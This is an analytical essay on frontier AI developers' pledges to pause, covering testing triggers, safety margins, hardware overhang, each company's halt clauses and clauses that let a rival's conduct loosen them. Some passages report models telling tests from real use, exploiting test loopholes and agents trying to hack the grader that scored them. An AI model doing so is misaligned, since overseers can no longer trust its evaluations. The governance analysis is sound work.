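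Models pass the easy tests long before anyone can show that they would succeed at the hard task. Karnofsky calls this interval the "grey zone". Anthropic entered it in May 2025, when it switched on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

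Experience has exposed a serious problem with triggers, described by one of the people who designed them. A company that stops whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous ability does so on evidence that convinces few outsiders, but if it waits for proof, it may already have run the risk for a year. METR worried in 2023 about a related problem, that tests would constantly give false alarms.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues raised this as a future possibility in 2024. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 also tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored their performance.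 He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

How much a model can weaken a trigger by gaming its tests depends on the test. A model that recognises a test of its honesty can behave well until the test is over. Faking a lack of ability is harder, because testers can fine-tune the model on the task and see whether its performance jumps. But fine-tuning helps only if testers can trust the score, and an agent that can reach the grader can change the score. A developer that relies on triggers therefore needs to design its tests well and prevent the model from tampering with them.

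Even with accurate tests, someone has to decide which result should trigger a pause. METR suggested a threshold at which a model could make most people with a life-sciences degree as effective at developing a biological weapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only a tenth of them. Nobody can answer that without a stated probability of harm. Anthropic called one kind of accident "unlikely", and Campos noted that it makes a huge difference whether this means one in ten or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs with no more than one expected core-damage accident in 10,000 years.

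Campos also asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that a model at ASL-3, Anthropic's level for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, would cause human extinction. Several answered above 1%, and one answered 5%. This was an informal poll of acquaintances, so the figures are weak evidence on their own. Christiano thought it well over 90% likely that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, but that still leaves room for a failure rate of several per cent, which no nuclear regulator would accept.

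People can also reinterpret a vague trigger once it occurs. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* illustrates this by imagining the promises a careful person might have written in 2020, such as pausing if an AI behaved deceptively or feigned agreement with its makers' goals. Models have since done or nearly done the things on that list, so on this argument companies should pause now. Triggers are easy to pick in hindsight, and someone writing in 2020 might have meant something more serious than what has happened so far, but that doubt is a reason to write triggers precisely.

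### A safety margin in numbers

Companies can allow for imperfect tests by stopping early. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, called for testing models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute level that worried it.

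Suppose that a model becomes able to help a novice build a weapon at 600 units of effective compute, and that a sixfold margin makes the test trigger at 100. If the developer tests at 96 units, it finds nothing and keeps training until the next test at 384, four times as many. That test triggers and training stops before the model reaches 600, so the margin has worked, but little of it is left. In the worst case, the developer stops just below 400 units, and the danger level is only about 1.5 times as high.

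That remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover every other error. Suppose that, after the test, users find better prompts and tools that are worth a doubling of effective compute. The model at 384 units now performs like one at 768 and can help the novice, although the developer followed its policy exactly. The developer could guard against a doubling by testing more often or by widening the margin. OpenAI's first framework required tests at every twofold increase, which with the same sixfold margin would leave a factor of 3. A twelvefold margin with the original testing interval would also leave a factor of 3, but it would lower the trigger from 100 units to 50. With a large enough margin, the halt would be triggered so early that it would be very close to an immediate pause.

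The margins look even smaller when measured in time. On top of the yearly tripling in training spending, Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient each year. Together, the three make effective compute grow about 10.5-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin covers about nine months of progress, and a fourfold gap between tests uses up seven of them. The remaining factor of 1.5 would give the developer about two months to notice and correct any mistake. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If so, the developer would have less than two months.

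The example also assumes that abilities grow smoothly with effective compute. Bengio and colleagues warned that unforeseen abilities can appear without anyone programming them. Even a large margin gives little protection against an ability that arrives suddenly or that nobody designed a test for.

### Stored-up computing power

Opponents of an immediate pause also argue that it could lead to a sudden jump afterward, because of the stockpile of chips that worried Christiano. Researchers call this stockpile a hardware overhang. The size of the jump would depend on which activities continue during the pause.

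At 2024 growth rates, effective compute would grow about 110-fold in two years. If a two-year ban on training runs above a certain size let developers keep buying chips and improving their algorithms as before, they could in principle make the whole 110-fold jump as soon as it ended. AI would then be roughly as advanced as it would have been without the ban, but there would have been no intermediate models that might have given warning. If the ban also discouraged investors, so that spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms still improved, the jump would be about twelvefold. That is still alarming, but developers would be about eleven months behind where they would have been without the ban. If the ban also covered chip production and algorithm research, as in Karnofsky's ideal pause, there would be little room for a jump when it ended.

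The middle case seems the most likely for a partial ban, since companies buy chips largely to train and run better models. A commenter under Christiano's essay made this point and added that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for a hardware overhang. The lack of precedent is weak evidence against an overhang, because the world has rarely frozen a technology's largest projects while their components kept improving. Another commenter, under *AI pause will likely backfire*, thought progress might partly catch up after a pause, so powerful AI would arrive later but the critical period just before it would be shorter. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much useful safety work has to wait for the critical period.

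In 2023, Karnofsky's view of a pause depended on politics as much as on hardware. Karnofsky thought a US law with broad public support would probably be good if it stopped training runs larger than those of the day until scientists could convincingly bound the risk. Even without any limit on hardware, such a law would show other countries how serious the threat was. Karnofsky thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and there was a good chance that the next president would cancel it, but had little confidence in either judgement.

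The overhang objection counts against any pause that is temporary or leaves out hardware and algorithms, whenever the pause starts. It therefore isn't really an argument for waiting, though people often use it as one. If every developer halted at a capability threshold in 2027 and stayed halted for two years, chips would pile up then too, and the jump afterwards would start from more capable models than if they had paused earlier.

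### The use of extra time

Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or hacking, so studying the dangers of advanced AI on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that time, Amodei has proposed pacing development.

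Karnofsky disagreed at the time. *We're Not Ready*, written in October 2023, gives as one reason for a pause that researchers could "already learn a huge amount" about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) by studying the models of the day. He and Amodei can't both be right about the models of 2023. Amodei has a point that nobody could study a swarm of hacking agents before one existed. But he also runs a company that grew enormously by not pausing in 2023, and that company has an interest in concluding that the right time to slow down has only just come.

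A pause would also allow time for work other than safety research on models. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that security against theft was not yet good enough and could take years to build, and Anthropic's difficulties with state-backed attackers in 2026 support this. Security engineers didn't need a more capable model to start that work. Soares had little hope that alignment research would succeed soon and wanted the time for other routes, such as improving human intelligence, so Amodei's objection does not apply to Soares's case for a pause.

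If a year of delay is worth more now than it was in 2023, and the world can pause only once, it should pause late. But a late pause requires laws that let governments stop developers, and inspectors who can tell whether a developer in another country has stopped. Those take years to prepare, and the models of 2023 were already good enough for governments to begin that work.

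## What did developers promise to halt, and who decides?

What a developer must stop, and when, depends on the exact wording of its policy and on who interprets it. The wording of these policies has changed a good deal since 2023, and one company changed its policy in the same month it first had to apply it.

### The pledge made in Seoul

The promise to halt comes at the end of the fourth of eight commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. In AGORA's copy, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot mitigate its risks to below their thresholds. The pledge covers training as well as release and makes no exception for competition. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitments to halt their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

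Each company sets its own thresholds and should take input from its home government "as appropriate". It may base a threshold on what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The company also assesses the risk of its own models. Just before the halt clause, the signatories promise to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk "would stay below" the threshold.

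The words "would stay" let a company count safeguards it has not built yet. Company A, from the earlier example, found in March that its model could help novices make a biological weapon, and it expected to have working filters by September. A could say in good faith that the risk would stay below its threshold, because it would not release the model until the filters worked, and it could go on training all summer. The halt clause would not apply to A either, since it covers only cases where mitigations "cannot be applied". Letting A continue seems fair if it also protects the weights from theft. But a company whose engineers had no idea how to build the filters could make the same claim out of optimism.

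The commitments are voluntary and name nobody to enforce them. Signatories must explain how outsiders help to judge the risks, "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The most useful line for outsiders is a note at the end, which requires that people be able to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. Most company frameworks are too vague to allow this.

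### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic had made its own promise eight months before Seoul. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level requires containment measures, mainly against theft, before the company trains or stores such a model. It also requires deployment measures before anyone uses the model, including the company's own staff. Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could not comply with the measures for the relevant level.

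Under the policy, if a warning test triggered during training and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If they were not ready, it would pause training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and a group including its chief executive and head of security would decide whether to delete them.

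Anthropic could also conclude that the test had been too cautious, in which case it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. This is the weakest point of the procedure, because a company under pressure to resume has a reason to find fault with the test, and the procedure does not specify who makes that judgement. The board would still have to approve the amendment after consulting the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust.

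The promise was also weaker for a model that customers were already using. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated such a model's capabilities, it would stop selling the model to new customers and check for an emergency, but it would not withdraw the model by default. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.

In one clause, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. This was a practical promise, because a company that hasn't budgeted for a pause will find it much harder to begin one. Version 2.2, from 2025, keeps the pause drills and a promise to prepare "internal stakeholders" for a pause, but drops the financial planning.

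In other respects version 2.2 was stricter. If the company could not show that a model was well short of a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made what Anthropic called the "ultimate determination" about both the model's abilities and the safeguards. They had to share their decision and the underlying reports with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The policy gave neither body a vote on an individual model, although a board can always overrule its chief executive. About once a year, an outside firm would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether it had judged the risk correctly.

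The amendment rules were the same in both versions. Anthropic published each new text before it took effect, so readers could see a change coming, but the company could still loosen a requirement that was about to apply. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels, and switched on its ASL-3 protections two months later.

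Version 2.2 also took effect in May 2025, and it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. It now excluded every "sophisticated" insider, meaning any employee who has standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals) than from theft by one of a small number of employees. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

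The current policy, Anthropic's version 3.4 of July 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause.

### How a company could comply without stopping

Anthropic's first policy seemed to promise a pause if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. In that situation, section 6.2 of version 2.2 lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve "interim measures" that are quicker or simpler and "provide the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard". For a released model, Anthropic's examples are blocking some responses, sending questions in a risky field to a weaker model, and making automatic monitoring more sensitive. Its example for security is keeping the weights on an isolated network.

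Suppose Company A had adopted this text, and its filters could not tell a dangerous biology question from a harmless one. It could comply without pausing release by blocking all advanced biology questions, or passing them to an older model, and releasing the new model in March to customers who wanted it for programming. If its security already met the ASL-3 standard, it could also keep training, because the policy let training continue whether or not the safeguards for release were ready.

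If A's security fell short, it could store the existing model on an isolated network, but it could not train an equally capable or stronger model until it met the full security standard. This is the firmest halt in version 2.2, but it covers only theft, a problem engineers know fairly well how to work on.

If interim measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one, or delete the weights. The company added that these "stronger restrictions should rarely be necessary". It also promised that if several interim measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least.

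This is not necessarily a loophole, because if blocking biology questions protects the public as well as the full standard would, stopping the release of a programming assistant adds no safety. Bengio and colleagues asked companies for specific safety measures, and this is one. The weakness is that the two executives who want to release the model also judge whether the assurance is "the same". They had to share their plan with the board and the Trust, but no outsider had to agree.

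Other developers also planned to respond to danger mainly with safeguards. METR (2025) compared the published frameworks and reported that developers promise to strengthen the security of their model weights and their protections for released models as models approach capability thresholds. Developers would resort to a halt if those measures failed.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical in four fields: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. Restricting a model to trusted users could count as a safeguard.

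Under OpenAI's framework, a forecast was enough to halt training. In one example, a new prompting technique leads the company's testers to predict critical hacking ability within six months, once a model finishes training. Training then stops until safeguards can keep the risk at high or below. Acting on forecasts gives a company time to build safeguards before it needs them. However, the framework exempted "safety-enhancing development", which is often hard to separate from other work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

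OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the final decision. That person also appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, the staff who gave advice. The decision could be made without the group, which OpenAI said could not "filibuster", and the board could reverse it. The group was to recommend measures "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while not compromising safety", and OpenAI described a pause as a last resort that might be necessary. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger TheZvi found the document better than expected but "very vague" in several places, and warned that it relied on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

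Version 2, of April 2025, kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI said it dropped the lower two because they had played no part in its decisions. A critic argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that they had helped outsiders think about how dangerous each model was, on a scale from harmless to too dangerous to train. Without the lower levels, it is harder to tell when a model is nearing a threshold, but the change did not affect what OpenAI had to stop.

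The requirements OpenAI set for the High level vary by field. A model with High hacking ability needs the usual safeguards before release, and also safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. High ability in improving AI itself requires only stronger security.

The halt clause requires OpenAI to stop development at Critical only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is much less work than building them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during the development of a Critical model, so on a fair reading OpenAI has to build them before it continues.

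OpenAI also changed which abilities count as Critical, lowering the threshold for hacking but removing self-copying. The 2023 definition for hacking required a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which may be an impossible standard. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". In 2023, a model was also Critical if it could steal its own weights past OpenAI's security, or survive and copy itself on the open internet. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-copying to a list of research topics because it thought the account of how this would cause harm was not yet mature. Its listed response is to amend the framework to make self-copying a tracked category. Until it does, self-copying alone does not trigger a halt.

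OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. OpenAI accurately calls the second test a lagging indicator, since a company that relied on it would learn that AI progress had become five times faster only after several months. The first test is meant to give earlier warning, but deciding whether a model is "superhuman" takes a great deal of judgement.

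OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The Critical rules, which contained the only clause that halted training, were therefore provisional from the start. By August 2026, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, sets out how the company meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says it will continue to use and develop. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is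 acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that training needs approval too, but the framework does not explicitly require training to stop.

The rules for changing this document are looser than Anthropic's in one respect. Several senior officers can propose changes, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. Material changes go to a committee of the board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, so the public could learn of a weaker rule up to a month after the update.

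### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu.ai

OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that Google DeepMind and Meta have also published thresholds at which they would consider the risk unacceptable. Under Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, of May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put further deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise tests. It could therefore run a better test instead of pausing. Under the 2025 versions, Google's internal governance bodies must approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability.

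Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, has the bluntest wording. It prescribes "Stop development" for a critical-risk model and "Do not release" for a high-risk one. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned release. A model that made an attack much easier would fall into a lower category if the attacker could do the same thing another way. A leadership team at Meta makes the decision.

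OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. This baseline is more cautious than Meta's, because a danger still counts if other recent AI models also pose it.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It set a numerical condition for release: a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests that it is supposed to refuse. An outsider with the same list of requests could check this, which is more than most frameworks allow. But a precise rule can still be a weak one. A model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests passes, and a determined attacker can ask 25 times. The figure also concerns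 release and not training. The framework provides for temporarily shutting down a system whose continued operation would substantially raise the chance of a catastrophe.

Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories. All of them had agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, but Zhipu.ai appears to have published none by the end of that year. Its promise to halt therefore rested only on the Seoul text, with no stated thresholds.

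### Is the vagueness justified?

Much of the companies' discretion under these documents comes from a few ordinary words. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk. Anthropic's version 2.2 required it to reduce interim risk to "acceptable levels", and its executives "may" approve interim measures. Someone inside the company has to decide each time what is sufficient or acceptable. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised more clarity about what "sufficiently minimize" means. Under version 2, it identifies each way that harm could happen, chooses a safeguard for it, and sets how effective that safeguard must be. The method is sensible, but OpenAI chooses the required level, and it warns readers not to treat its published examples as a definitive checklist.

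The developers reply that the science of testing is too young for fixed rules. When OpenAI launched its first framework, its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, said, "We really need to have science," according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI described the framework's thresholds as "speculative".

Anthropic's first year provides the best evidence for this reply. Version 1.0 contained several firm numbers, including the sixfold safety margin and a test at least every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had fallen short of some of them (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, though it said the extra time had improved the results. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because no available technique could do that with confidence. Some tests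 had left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better system for tracking its compliance. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure and extended the interval to six months.

If Anthropic is right that the three-month testing interval forced its teams to rush, that fixed rule did harm. The safety margin is harder to judge. Nobody could measure it, so putting a number on it implied false precision, but uncertainty about the size of a safety margin is normally a reason to make it larger. Anthropic instead replaced it with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next test. Its rule that a model counts as dangerous unless the company can show otherwise makes up for some of that loss, but only to the extent that the company applies the rule strictly.

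Immature science is also only a partial excuse for the vagueness. Nobody can write down the exact score at which a model becomes able to help a terrorist. But companies do not need better tests to let a board approve a release decision instead of merely receiving it, to let an outside reviewer check more than the paperwork, or to publish a change sooner than the month OpenAI allows itself.

Anthropic now accepts part of this. In its current policy, it calls fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that a system is safe. It also acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment, and says the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. This is close to the scientists' proposal that developers make safety cases to regulators.

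### The halt clauses under the four questions

| Framework | What triggers the stop? | What stops? | Exception for competition | Who decides, and who can change the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The company cannot keep risks below thresholds it has set | Development and deployment | None | Each company, which may change its approach if it gives public reasons |
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | A warning test triggers and the measures for the next level are not ready | Training, release or both | Extreme emergency only | The company; the board approves changes after consulting the Trust |
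| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | The company cannot show that a model is below a threshold, and neither full nor interim safeguards are ready | Release; also training of equal or stronger models if security falls short | Yes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves changes after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High risk after safeguards (release) or critical risk after safeguards (training), including forecasts | Release, or further development apart from safety work | None | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse decisions |
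| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | High or Critical ability without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; further development at Critical | Yes | Leadership, advised by staff and overseen by a board committee |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk above an acceptable level | Release; no explicit stop to training | None | OpenAI; its lawyers oversee changes, and material ones go to a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board |
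| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability without an approved safety case | General release | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | High risk (release), or a unique ability to enable a catastrophe that Meta cannot mitigate (training) | Release, or development | None as such, but the ability must be unique to the model | A leadership team at Meta |

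## How can a rival's conduct loosen a developer's safeguards?

Under several of the frameworks in the last section, a developer that would otherwise have to hold back a model may be able to go ahead with weaker safeguards once a rival has done something more dangerous. The usual justification is that safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help from another model that has none.

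This reasoning relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already cause. Absolute risk is the total risk from a developer's model, regardless of other models. A model can fail an absolute test and pass a marginal one, so the choice of test can determine whether a developer has to stop.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI put its competitor clause in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical ability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI argued that this could make severe harm much more likely and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". The clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the field where the rival's system is dangerous, so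 a rival's unguarded biology model would not justify weaker protection against hacking.

Before adjusting anything, OpenAI has to rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

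The clause is broader than OpenAI's announcement of the same day, which said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system". Under the framework itself, the rival only needs to have developed one. A model that a rival never released could therefore loosen OpenAI's rules, although it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm what a competitor keeps on its own servers.

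The clause affects development as well as releases. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a rival's conduct lowers the standard for "adequate", OpenAI can meet it and resume development sooner.

Two news reports misstated the clause's conditions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does extend to Critical models, but the rival's safeguards must also be worse than OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI may adjust only if overall risk does not increase. The clause actually allows any increase that OpenAI does not consider meaningful.

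### Who checks the four conditions?

OpenAI checks all of them. Its Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, would assess the evidence. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. The chief executive or a delegate would then decide. A committee of the board could review the decision, and the board could reverse it.

To confirm that a rival has triggered the clause, OpenAI would need to show that the rival's system has the dangerous ability and lacks comparable safeguards. This is easiest for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test. With a model behind an online service, testers can measure how often it gives dangerous answers but can't see how the company monitors its users. A rival that catches and bans dangerous users within minutes, for example, could appear to have weak safeguards if it keeps its methods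 secret.

The High level also covers a wide range of ability, so a rival's model may have only just crossed the threshold while OpenAI's is close to Critical. The clause treats the two as equivalent, although the rival's model could not replace OpenAI's in a difficult attack.

Outsiders can easily see whether OpenAI has made a public acknowledgement, but the clause sets no deadline for it. OpenAI would not have to name the rival, list the safeguards it was relaxing or tell any government. The exception METR suggested in 2023 was much more demanding because it would have required the developer to tell the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

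Hardly anyone could check the judgement about overall risk. OpenAI would have to estimate the world's risk with and without the adjustment, and it has published no method for doing so. Later events would probably not show whether the judgement was right either. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe rose from 1% to 1.05%, the most likely outcome in any given year would still be no catastrophe.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no protection, since any working filter would satisfy it. If the rival has some safeguards, the two companies are harder to compare because safeguards differ in kind. OpenAI might have better filters while the rival checks its customers' identities more carefully, and each could then accuse the other of recklessness. One blogger who reviewed the framework proposed that OpenAI use the clause only if its model is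 no more capable than the rival's and its protections clearly include everything the rival does, with a trusted third party judging both points. That condition would be much better, though the rival would have to give the third party access.

The clause has no end date and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves its own or withdraws its model. An open-weight model can't really be withdrawn, because copies remain on other people's computers.

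These gaps support the conclusion of Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that OpenAI's text guarantees no protective practice. OpenAI has added safeguards under the framework, but their claim is about its wording. They have a strong case there, since OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks".

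### Baseline risk in ordinary decisions

OpenAI also considers rivals' models in a passage that has received much less attention. Before any release of a High model, its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group considers the model's ability, the harm that might follow, how well the safeguards work and "the baseline risk from other deployments". For the last of these, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public information about their protections.

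None of the four conditions applies to this step. If a rival's model already gives novices good advice on making a known biological weapon, the group could find fairly weak filters on OpenAI's model sufficient because they leave the world about as dangerous as before. OpenAI would not have to describe this as an adjustment, and the public might learn only that the group found the safeguards sufficient.

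On a more charitable reading, the group may note what rivals are doing, but any real lowering of the standard has to go through the competitor clause. OpenAI's text doesn't make clear which reading is right. Its list of changes includes both its approach to reckless rivals and a new emphasis on marginal risk that takes account of what other companies already sell, which suggests that OpenAI intended the market to count in ordinary decisions too.

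Outsiders could more easily tell when a developer had loosened its safeguards if its normal standard were clear. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version clearly better overall, but objected that the passages on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI had promised, for example, that skilled testers would need at least a month to get round its filters, outsiders could see when that dropped to a week.

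Rivals have less influence over how OpenAI rates its models, because in biology it compares them with the tools available in 2021, no matter how many dangerous models other companies have released since. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards, it would therefore still have to publish the rating and some account of the safeguards, and readers could at least ask why they were weaker than the previous ones.

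### Clauses at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic wrote such an exception before OpenAI did. Its policy of September 2023 allowed for an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but only if AI would help with the defence. It would consult governments and publish how much computing power it was using. An ordinary commercial rival with poor filters would not have met this test.

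In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that clause with a broader one, in a footnote to its second policy. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent measures, and its actions therefore posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would add little to that risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

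OpenAI's clause, written six months later, is stricter than Anthropic's footnote in some ways. It requires OpenAI to wait until the rival has acted, confirm this rigorously and stay more protective than the rival, none of which the footnote required. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, committed to pressing for a law that would make the exception unnecessary. That commitment matters because regulation could make the industry less dangerous, while the exception lets one company adapt to the danger. Neither of Anthropic's clauses is still in force. The footnote lasted through the 2025 versions, and the February 2026 rewrite replaced it with new commitments that also depend on competitors.

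Google DeepMind takes a more general position. In the 2025 versions of its framework, the company said that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, because some measures do society little good unless every relevant company takes them. This reasoning is convincing for security. If five companies hold equally dangerous models and only one guards its weights well, thieves can steal from the other four. But Google sets no conditions like OpenAI's. It does not have to confirm anything about a particular rival or keep its safeguards stronger than the worst rival's, and it might not adopt the protocols themselves.

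Meta's framework of February 2025 halts work only on models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it has no separate competitor clause. Suppose Meta has halted work on a model, and then another company releases one that enables the same attack. Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable that attack, so it would no longer belong in the critical category. Meta would not have to compare its safeguards with the other company's or announce a change of standard, because its written standard would not have changed.

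OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks treat a rival's release differently. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a model, with an announcement, but the model keeps its rating. Under Meta's framework, the rating itself may fall. Meta's approach makes it harder for outsiders to follow what is happening, because a company can truthfully report that none of its models is critical while the combined danger from them grows.

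### A worked example

Suppose that in June, Company B from the earlier example releases a model with no real filters that helps novices make a biological weapon. Everyone agrees that there is a 1% chance per year that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Company A has a similar model with weak filters, and releasing it would add 0.05 percentage points to that chance. Before B's release, A had promised never to release a model that carried more than a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per year. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm.

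Under an absolute test, A must not release the model, because the 0.05% yearly risk it adds is five times A's limit. Under a marginal test, A compares the world with its model to the world without it. The yearly risk would rise from 1% to 1.05%, an increase of one-twentieth, and A's leaders could sincerely say that this isn't a meaningful increase.

The same figures could also support the opposite conclusion. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, an extra 0.05 percentage points of annual risk means 500 more expected deaths a year. Nobody would call that meaningless if A were the only company. The risk B has created makes A's contribution look small but doesn't reduce it. A developer that uses the word "meaningfully" therefore needs to say whether it is measuring added risk as a share of the existing risk or as an absolute amount, and OpenAI has not.

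Suppose that ten developers, including A, are in the same position and reason in the same way. Each adds 0.05 percentage points and passes its own marginal test, but together they raise the world's risk by half, from 1% to 1.5%. If all ten had kept to their original limit of 0.01%, the total would have been at most 1.1%.

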